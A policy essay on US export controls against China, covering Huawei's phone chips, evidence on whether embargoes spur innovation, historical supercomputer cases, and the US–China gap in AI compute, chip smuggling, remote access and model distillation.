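If the aim was to remove Huawei from the phone business or permanently deny it 7-nanometre chips, the sanctions failed. They cut off its supply of such chips for just under three years, from TSMC's last delivery to the release of the Mate 60 Pro, and Huawei had stockpiles to cover most of that time.

The sanctions worked much better at delaying Huawei and raising its costs. Huawei was once among the leading chip customers, but it is now at least five years behind, has lost most of its foreign phone sales, and has too little chip capacity to meet demand. Its return does not cancel these losses. People who treat the Mate 60 Pro as proof that the sanctions failed are comparing Huawei with its low point in 2021 instead of with where it would have been without them.

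The benefit to the United States is less clear. Much of Huawei's foreign business went to other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi, so the ban hurt China less than it hurt Huawei. It also gave SMIC a customer that had been having its best designs made in Taiwan. Any security benefit must come mainly from the lag in chips, which affects more than phones.

Most of that lag now depends on access to ASML's EUV machines rather than to TSMC, the chokepoint Washington used in 2020. Huawei replaced TSMC with a Chinese factory in three years, at least for older kinds of chip, but China has found no replacement for the EUV machines. Yu said in September 2026 that Chinese manufacturers were still working towards one.

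## Whether being cut off makes a country innovate

Many critics of export controls think controls usually strengthen the target's industry, because a country that can't buy a technology will work harder to invent its own. Lewis gives the example of Turkey, which developed drones such as the Bayraktar after the United States refused to sell it American ones, and now competes with American makers. The sanctions on Huawei also helped SMIC by giving it a huge new customer.

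The economic argument is that an embargo removes foreign competitors from the home market, which raises the return on domestic research. The embargo also takes away foreign equipment and knowledge that researchers use, but the claim is that the higher return can outweigh this loss.

Suppose a Chinese toolmaker could develop a precision lathe for 100 million yuan. While American lathes are on sale, it expects its own to earn only 60 million in profit before development costs, so it doesn't try. If an export control keeps American lathes out, the expected profit rises to 200 million and the project is worthwhile. But if the toolmaker also loses access to American instruments, and this raises its development costs to 250 million, the project still doesn't pay. In either case, factories that wanted American lathes have to manage without them for some years.

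An increase in research does not by itself show that a control backfired. A company can spend more on research without inventing anything useful, or file more patents without making a product as good as the one it can no longer buy. Even if it does match that product, it may only have gained what trade would have supplied sooner.

### The 2007 China Rule

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the claim and concerns a US rule of June 2007, often called the China Rule. The rule required exporters of certain dual-use goods to get a licence if they knew, or had reason to know, that a Chinese buyer would put the goods to military use.

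The July 2006 draft covered goods in 77 customs categories. Officials dropped 18 of these, including textile machinery and laboratory reagents, after companies objected. The remaining 59 included jet engines, machine tools, lasers and navigation instruments. Liu and colleagues compared about 10,000 Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2013. They counted a firm as exposed if it had imported goods in any of the 59 categories before 2007. The comparison firms had imported goods in the dropped categories but none in the 59.

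Like Albertson and colleagues' study of listed companies, this one uses difference-in-differences, so it subtracts the change at the comparison firms from the change at the exposed firms. The results were:

| Measure | Change at exposed firms, relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled imports from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled imports from all countries | −55.4% |
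| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Applications in the controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

Some of these percentage increases are small in absolute terms because most of the firms had no patents. Liu and colleagues used a scale that gives less weight to the largest firms. On that scale, the 41.3 per cent increase is a rise from about 0.24 to 0.34 patent applications per firm a year, or one more application a year for every ten firms.

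The figure for research spending is less reliable. About two thirds of the firms spent nothing on research before 2007, and a rise from zero has no meaningful percentage. The formula produces one anyway, and it would be different if the data were in yuan instead of thousands of yuan. A simpler measure is the share of firms doing any research, which rose by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 32 per cent.

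Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods had the largest increase. Their applications for related patents rose by 361 per cent, from about 0.02 to 0.09 per supplier a year, or one more application a year for every 14 suppliers. Their other patents did not increase significantly. This fits the claim well, since these suppliers had the most to gain from the loss of American competitors. But Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, and some of those firms may have won their customers after 2007 because they had developed a good substitute. If so, the figure overstates how a typical 2007 supplier responded.

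### Did the rule cause the increase?

The method works only if both groups would have changed equally without the rule. Their research and patenting had followed similar trends until 2007, which supports that assumption, but officials did not choose the 18 dropped categories at random. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls for the People's Republic* (2007) explains that they gave most weight to an item's military use. They also considered how much of it American companies exported and whether China could get it elsewhere, especially from its own factories. So they tended to drop goods that China could already make. Chinese suppliers of those goods had less left to invent, so their patenting might have grown more slowly even without the rule.

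Chinese policy is another possible cause. In February 2006 Beijing published a 15-year science plan whose major projects included advanced machine tools, large aircraft and wireless communications. These projects overlap much more with the controlled categories than with the dropped ones. Liu and colleagues adjusted for anything that affected a whole county in a given year, but that adjustment would not remove the effect of a national programme for particular industries.

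Some of the results depended on the choice of comparison firms. Pairing each exposed firm with a very similar one still showed a rise in patents, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Weighting the comparison firms to match the exposed firms' past trends showed a statistically significant rise in the amount of research spending, but not in total patents. The increase in patents for the controlled technologies was the most robust result.

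Part of the 89.5 per cent fall in imports comes from the way the study sorted firms. By definition, the comparison firms had imported no controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of such goods could not fall. Some exposed firms' imports would have fallen even without the rule, since a factory that bought a lathe in 2005 may not need another for years. When Liu and colleagues compared products instead of firms, they again found that imports of controlled goods from the United States fell, but the evidence was much weaker.

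The rule was also narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected it to require new licences for only about $5 million worth of goods a year. Liu and colleagues attribute the much larger fall to cautious American exporters, who avoided doubtful sales because they could not tell which customers had military links. This is plausible, but the customs categories are so broad that they include laptops and headphones, which most Chinese firms could still buy. If many of the exposed firms never lost access to anything important, the study is weaker evidence of what happens to firms that do.

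### Patents after an Entity List listing

Companies on the Entity List have lost access to American technology more clearly than the importers of 2007 did. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied Chinese manufacturing and information technology companies, publicly traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen, that the United States added to the list between 2018 and 2022. They matched each one with a similar company not on the list and found no significant change in research spending.

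Earlier studies reported that listed companies did more research, but most measured research spending as a share of assets. Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6 per cent in the year of listing. If a company's assets fall from 100 million to 94 million yuan while it keeps spending 5 million on research, its ratio rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent even though it is doing no more research. But the fall in assets was not significant under another method, and the study followed companies for only a year after listing, which may be too short for them to start new projects.

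Huawei, which was not in the sample because its shares are not publicly traded, did spend more. Hayakawa and Yang report that its research budget rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. But the budget's growth slowed from about 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018 to about 12 per cent a year over the next four years. The sanctions did not stop Huawei from expanding its research, but the figures don't show that they sped it up.

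Patent studies differ even on the direction of the effect. *Trading Quality for Quantity* (2025) followed 2,891 Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023 and found that those affected by a listing filed about 28 per cent more applications. It measured quality roughly by the share of applications that the Chinese patent office granted within 18 months. This share averaged about 9 per cent across all companies, and listing reduced it by almost four percentage points. At those rates, a company that used to file 100 applications and receive nine quick grants would file 128 and receive about seven.

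Quick grants are an imperfect measure of quality, because companies must ask for fast examination and the patent office favours fields that the government considers strategic. That may be why the decline was concentrated in fields that industrial policy did not support. Still, Chinese companies file patents to obtain subsidies or please officials, so a higher patent count alone is weak evidence of better technology.

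*Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found that listed companies' patents fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent when adjusted for quality by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Those without such partners filed somewhat more patents than before. Patenting also rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, much as it did among Chinese suppliers after the 2007 rule.

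These results suggest that each side of the economic argument is right about some companies. Companies that relied on American knowledge lost more than they gained, while some that sold substitutes, or had never worked with Americans, had more reason to innovate.

The incentive to innovate also depends on how completely a country is cut off. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more of it, according to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026). A Chinese factory that could switch to a Japanese machine had less reason to pay a Chinese toolmaker to develop one.

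### India's PARAM

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP supercomputer with two processors. The United States refused, fearing that India would use it for weapons research, and in 1987 approved a slower model with one processor for weather forecasting. The next year India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years to build a supercomputer.

C-DAC completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. With 256 processors, it had a theoretical peak of a billion calculations a second, about twice that of the Cray that India had been refused. India's national aeronautics laboratory had already built a small parallel computer in 1986. But C-DAC's project was largely a response to the refusal, so PARAM is good evidence that denial can increase research effort.

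PARAM is weaker evidence that India matched the denied product. Weather forecasting was an important reason India wanted a Cray, and machines of PARAM's kind did badly at it, as did the workstation clusters of the 1990s. The X-MP was also an early-1980s design, and by 1991 Cray was selling the C90, whose peak speed was about 16 times PARAM's.

India and Turkey could respond quickly when the United States refused to sell to them, partly because other countries kept selling them parts. India's PARAM supercomputer used processors from the British company Inmos, and Turkey's early Bayraktar drones used Canadian cameras and Austrian engines.

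C-DAC sold PARAM machines in India and a few abroad, but India did not develop a supercomputer industry that could compete with foreign makers. Indian machines still depend on imported processors. PARAM Siddhi-AI, which ranked 63rd in the world in November 2020, uses Nvidia chips.

### China's TaihuLight and Tianhe-2

China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013 using Intel processors. Its builder, the National University of Defense Technology, planned to roughly double the machine's speed with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 the US government put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying they were involved in nuclear weapons work, and refused Intel a licence to supply the upgrade.

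In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on more than 40,000 Chinese processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. The refusal had come only 16 months earlier, which is too short a time to design a new processor and build a supercomputer around it, though people often present TaihuLight as its result. TaihuLight also came from a different organisation, which had been developing its own processors for about a decade and had used about 8,700 of them in the Sunway BlueLight, completed in 2011. TaihuLight shows that China could build the world's fastest computer without American processors, but not that the refusal caused it to.

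Tianhe-2 is a better test, because the refusal applied directly to its upgrade. The university replaced some of the Intel chips with its own processor, the Matrix-2000, and kept Intel's main processors. The upgraded machine appeared in the world rankings in 2018, about three years later than planned, and was nearly twice as fast as before. Some of the work on the new chip predated the refusal, since the university described it publicly in July 2015, only five months after the university was listed.

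Neither line of processors became a major commercial product. Their main customers were state supercomputing centres, and most other Chinese supercomputers of the time still used Intel chips. By 2021 the United States was trying to restrict these substitutes as well. That year it added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, including the chip designer Sunway Microelectronics, as Cao and colleagues note.

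### Compared with open trade

None of these studies shows that a country ended up ahead of where it would have been under open trade. Liu and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. The exposed firms' sales were 3.4 per cent lower, and their capital 5.7 per cent lower, than they would otherwise have been.

*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the findings more boldly, but the 2007 study leaves out most of that surge because its method subtracts any growth that both groups of firms shared. Chinese patent applications rose from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s to almost 1.6 million in 2022, mostly while China traded freely with the United States in most goods. Han, Jiang and Mei find that China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009, well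 before the chip controls, and then declined even as the two countries' technologies became more integrated.

Gains at the companies a control affects can also leave the rest of the economy worse off. Liu and colleagues cite research by Dzhamilya Nigmatulina, which found that Russian companies under sanctions after 2014 did better than others because of government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to listed Chinese companies rose by about 23 per cent. The Chinese government could have spent that money on other research, and a study of only the subsidised companies will leave out that forgone research.

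The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade kept British cotton yarn out of much of France. Réka Juhász found that the French regions with the most protection from British competition adopted more mechanised spinning, and that the effect lasted for decades. Being cut off can therefore help an industry establish itself. But Juhász compared regions within France, so the study does not show whether the country as a whole gained.

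## The conditions for successful denial, and whether they hold for China

Denial delayed Huawei's phone chips and probably delayed Soviet computing, but nobody has shown that it delayed China's satellites. The cases differ in who else could supply the technology, how fast it was improving and what the target could do for itself. They suggest seven conditions for successful denial:

1. Only a few suppliers outside the target country can make the technology, and the controls cover all of them.
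2. The technology improves faster than the target can copy it.
3. The target needs the technology in large quantities, so samples are not enough.
4. What the target gets around the controls is small beside what it needs.
5. The target is poor at putting acquired technology into production and wide use.
6. The allied governments that control the suppliers keep agreeing on what to refuse.
7. A delay is enough to serve the purpose of the embargo.

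Other writers have drawn up shorter lists. In their 2023 study for the Hoover Institution, Levin and colleagues concluded that controls work best when several countries coordinate them, the aims are clear and achievable, and the control list is short and current. Following Gustafson, they added that controls can preserve a military lead only where the United States is clearly ahead of every other country, including its allies. Galeev and Sastry put more weight on enforcement and argue that governments must be able to track goods after they leave the factory, which COCOM often could not do. Both lists mix circumstances with policy choices, such as the length of the control list, while the seven conditions above are mostly circumstances.

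| Condition | Soviet computers | Satellites for China | Huawei's phone chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers, all covered | Yes for supercomputers, no for PCs by 1989 | No, European makers could sell | Yes in 2020 |
| Fast-moving technology | Yes | No, Europe was already close behind | Yes, SMIC's lag has grown |
| Large quantities needed | By industry, but not by weapon designers | No | Yes, tens of millions a year |
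| Little gets around the controls | No for chipmaking tools | Mostly, apart from parts in French satellites | Mostly, once stockpiles ran out |
| Poor absorption | Yes in civilian industry, less so in military work | No | No |
| Allies aligned | Mostly | No | Yes, Taiwan complied |
| Delay is enough | Yes, for keeping a military lead | Unclear | Unclear, since punishment was also an aim |
| Result | Years behind, for disputed reasons | Lost American sales, unknown effect on China | At least five years behind, but still in business |

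Three cases can't show which of the seven conditions are essential. Soviet computing met most of them, but central planning would have held it back even without an embargo. The table is more useful for finding where China's position differs from the Soviet Union's than for predicting whether denial will succeed.

### Who can supply the chips

China has no foreign supplier outside the controls for the best AI chips, which depend on TSMC and ASML. COCOM had much less control over personal computers, which 70 vendors outside it were selling by 1989.

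A supplier within the controls can still serve a forbidden customer by mistake if another company orders the chips and hides who they are for. Galeev and Sastry write that TSMC may already have made millions of restricted AI chips for Huawei. US rules therefore require chip factories to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the factories can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule of November 2026 left factories fewer ways to show this when Washington has not approved the chip's designer.

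Control over older equipment is also weaker, because ASML still sells DUV machines in China. So the condition holds for the best chips and EUV machines, but only partly for the tools that make second-best chips.

### Whether Chinese chipmakers can catch up

Huawei is far behind Nvidia in both the speed of its AI chips and the number it makes. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the two and estimated that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

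Including other Chinese companies does not narrow the gap with Nvidia much. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, cites a projection that Huawei will have about 60 per cent of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. If market shares match computing power and other Chinese companies supply the rest of the market, Huawei and those companies would together produce about a fifteenth as much compute as Nvidia.

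The surge in Hart's title refers to one company, Biren, whose revenue rose nearly 2,000 per cent to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. That is less than a tenth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October. Market share can also mislead. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects both companies to dominate as Nvidia retreats, but Nvidia is retreating partly because Beijing is keeping its chips out.

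By Hart's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C answers requests at 60 to 70 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. In arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which developers use to run models cheaply, it is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's newer B300. The second comparison favours Nvidia because it designed the B300 with such arithmetic in mind.

Huawei's schedule is the best evidence that it is catching up. In September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that another version will be twice as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as expected. The 960 goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set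 to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But better designs do not give Huawei more factory space, and Peddie notes that the company admitted it could not meet demand.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. That August it reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. If capacity doubled and the share of chips that worked rose from 40 to 60 per cent, SMIC would make three times as many working chips.

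Even if Huawei tripled its output in a year, the gap would narrow only slightly, because other chipmakers are expanding too. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If Nvidia grew at that rate, its advantage over Huawei would fall from 25-fold to about 21-fold.

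High-bandwidth memory, whose export the United States also controls, is another constraint. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about two million stacks of it in 2026. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so two million would supply about 250,000 chips. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing left in Hong Kong have more than three times the combined computing power of those chips. The forecast may now understate China's supply, because Huawei has since developed its own memory.

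China's progress on EUV lithography could matter most in the long run. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. Copying an existing technology can be faster, especially with experienced staff, and Galeev and Sastry note that China has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC.

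The condition holds for now, because Chinese output is growing but not much faster than Nvidia's. It may not hold in 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. The note projects that if Washington enforced strict controls, the American lead in 2030 would be 17-fold with slow growth in Chinese chip production, but only 5-fold with fast growth.

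### How many chips China needs

China's data centres show that chips are scarce there even where electricity is plentiful. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest for AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computing equipment. It has about 7 per cent as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

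Chinese developers can get around part of this shortage by letting others run their models. Many publish their models for anyone to download, and data centres full of American chips now run them for customers (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). A Chinese company can therefore win users abroad without supplying the chips, but it still needs its own chips to train the next model.

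A bigger challenge to the condition is that AI is getting cheaper faster than any Cold War technology did. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, had been falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a country has 1/*g* of the compute that some use of AI requires today, and the requirement falls *r*-fold each year. If the controls hold the country's compute at that level, it must wait

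log *g* / log *r*

years. For example, imagine that offering a certain AI service to everyone in the country takes 100,000 chips, and the controls limit the country to 10,000. It has a tenth of what it needs. If the requirement falls 13-fold a year, the wait is log 10 / log 13, or about 11 months. If the requirement only halved every two years, roughly the pace of Cold War supercomputing, the wait would be 6.6 years.

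| Share of the required compute | Wait if the requirement falls 13-fold a year | Wait if it halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 months | 2 years |
| One tenth | 11 months | 6.6 years |
| One hundredth | 22 months | 13.3 years |

The same fall does not close the gap at the frontier, because the leader benefits too. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute, China has 10, and running one AI research assistant takes 10 units. The United States can run seven assistants and China can run one. A year later, each assistant needs one-thirteenth as much compute, so the United States can run 91 and China 13, which is still a ratio of seven to one. The United States can also use its extra compute for newer models that China doesn't yet have enough compute to train or run widely.

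China probably gains less than 13-fold a year. Epoch AI measured the cost of using models, not of training them, and some of the fall in cost presumably comes from better chips, which China can't buy under the controls. New methods also have to reach Chinese developers before they can save compute.

So a country needs large quantities of chips if it wants to keep up with the newest models, but within a year or two it may no longer need them to reach any fixed capability.

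### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's compute differ largely because they count different things. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 10 per cent of compute but 18 per cent of chips, because many of its chips are weaker models.

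Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. The method may therefore miss chips that Huawei makes in China and those that smugglers bring in through other countries.

The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan puts China's share much higher, at 21 per cent against 46 per cent for the United States (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures are for "global computing capacity", which apparently includes ordinary computing as well as AI. The website *US vs China* uses an older Epoch AI list of large AI clusters, which covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

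| Estimate | What it covers | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by 何 | AI compute acquired since 2022 | about 7 to 1 |
| *US vs China* | Known AI clusters, March 2025 | 7 or 8 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | All compute available to Chinese companies, forecast for 2027 | 6 or 7 to 1 |
| Wu, reported by Li | Apparently all computing | about 2 to 1 |

The three estimates for AI are close together. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a lead of seven to one means China has as much compute as the United States had about 20 months ago. At the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, the lag is about 25 months.

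The controls did not cause all of this lag, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. On the other hand, *US vs China* points out that a shortage of electricity limits how fast the United States can add data centres, which is much less of a problem in China.

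### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would double America's compute lead over China in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. This implies that without these measures, smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H200s would supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. At recent growth rates, doubling the lead would put China another seven to nine months behind in compute.

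Recent evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, over five times the AI capacity of Horinger. They also estimate from trade statistics that at least $11 billion worth arrived in 2026. The customs category includes ordinary servers, so this estimate depends on their judgement that servers averaging about $400,000 each must contain AI chips.

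Renting computing power abroad had no real counterpart in the Cold War. A Soviet institute that wanted to use a Cray generally had to get the machine into the country, whereas a Chinese AI developer can send its program and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result.

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had about 2.7 times as much compute as the licence threshold in the new US rule on remote access. A company just below the threshold could still train a model like V3, but it would take 2.7 times as long. Newer models generally need far more compute, so the threshold should constrain them much more. A company could also rent below the threshold in several places. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds data centres together only if they are networked to work as a unit, as a very large training run would require.

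Data centre companies were reacting by early December. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended related loans. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

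Some routes remain open. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

One argument for allowing some renting is that the owner of a rented chip can see who the customer is and cut off access, which is impossible with a chip that smugglers have taken to China. Rhodium Group therefore considers a policy that would route Chinese demand through the large American cloud companies. In that scenario, the American lead peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and falls to 3- to 5-fold by 2030. But cutting off a customer does not take back the models it has already trained.

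This condition did not hold up to late 2026, because China was getting a large part of its compute by circumventing the controls. It might hold in 2027 if Washington enforces the new rule. The rule's effect is still unknown, because existing operators have until 17 February to obtain a licence.

### How well China uses the technology

Soviet organisations often wasted the computers they managed to get. Galeev and Sastry describe how intelligence departments, ministries and factories bid against each other for the same Western products. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

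China has similar problems. Galeev and Sastry write that some companies and local governments stockpile AI chips inefficiently, and that Chinese officials hope to reduce this waste by coordinating the provinces better. In 2023, Levin and colleagues judged China better than the Soviet Union at adopting foreign technology but still weak at original innovation, which they blamed on heavy state control and poor links between universities and companies. State-owned and mixed-ownership companies accounted for about two thirds of China's business research spending in 2019.

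Chinese AI models are strong evidence on the other side. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year. China did not quite do so. The following April, Chan testified that the best Chinese models were still behind by "several months or more". In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months.

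*US vs China* cites a smaller gap from Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart in March 2026. The figure comes from a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. Such votes may not reveal differences on hard tasks, and Chan found a clear American lead in mathematics, programming and long tasks that a model does by itself.

Even a nine-month lag is less than half the 20 to 25 months by which China trails in compute, so Chinese developers are getting a lot out of the chips they have. They may also be getting help from American models.

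#### Training on a stronger model's answers

A developer can improve its model by sending a large number of questions to a stronger one and training its model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. The stronger model's maker has already done the trial and error that produced those answers, so the developer needs less compute to reach a similar level.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one American official considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the small lag in models partly reflects successful copying, and American companies could lengthen it by blocking suspicious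 accounts.

Distillation resembles the Soviet copying of chips, but it requires no factory. A developer that has collected a model's answers can use them to train its own model on any suitable chips. The chip controls do not stop this, because the answers travel over the internet as text. Washington is also not trying to control the export of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule deleted a control on weights that had been part of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

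A developer can't distil a model that an American company keeps for its own use, and it needs methods other than distillation to get ahead. It also still needs compute to run the finished model.

One condition for successful denial is that the target is poor at absorbing technology. China doesn't meet this condition in AI models. It may partly meet it in chip manufacturing, where SMIC's yields seem to be low, but that could also be because SMIC lacks the machines its competitors use. Good absorption makes each chip more useful to China, so China gains more from every chip that gets through and loses more from every chip withheld.

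### Whether suppliers' governments stay aligned

Allied governments still cooperate on EUV machines, but they agree much less about DUV machines and servicing. Galeev and Sastry quote Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the US export control office, who compared acting alone to "damming half the river". They add that COCOM already existed when transistors transformed electronics, while today Washington has to build a coalition with the technological competition already under way.

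The United States government has also been divided over its own policy. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between strict enforcement and open trade is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Allies will find it harder to match American controls if they can't predict them. The condition partly holds, and best for the machines that China finds hardest to replace.

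### What a delay is worth

COCOM's supporters could accept a delay because NATO only needed to keep its weapons ahead of Soviet ones. Whether a delay is enough for AI depends on what the US government wants to do with the time gained.

Delay is not enough if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from China permanently. A model good at finding software flaws may need too much compute for a Chinese company today, but falling costs could bring it within reach in a year or two. The delay would still have some value if companies used it to fix the flaws such a model can find.

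The case for a short delay is strongest if AI is about to speed up its own development. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that models may soon build their successors without human help, and that the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive lead. On this view, a lead of a few months at the right moment might matter more than a lead of years did in the Cold War. They also argue that American companies can risk slowing down for safety only if China slows down too.

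Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his allies regard AI self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. If its effects arrive gradually, a lead of several months brings no lasting advantage, and they think strict controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. They would rather sell to China and keep it dependent on American technology. But Beijing is already limiting purchases of the H200, so China may not accept that dependence.

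The condition therefore partly holds. A delay can serve a policy that needs time for a specific purpose, such as strengthening computer security or testing a new generation of models. To hold a permanent lead, the United States has to keep its advantage in the number of chips through each new generation.
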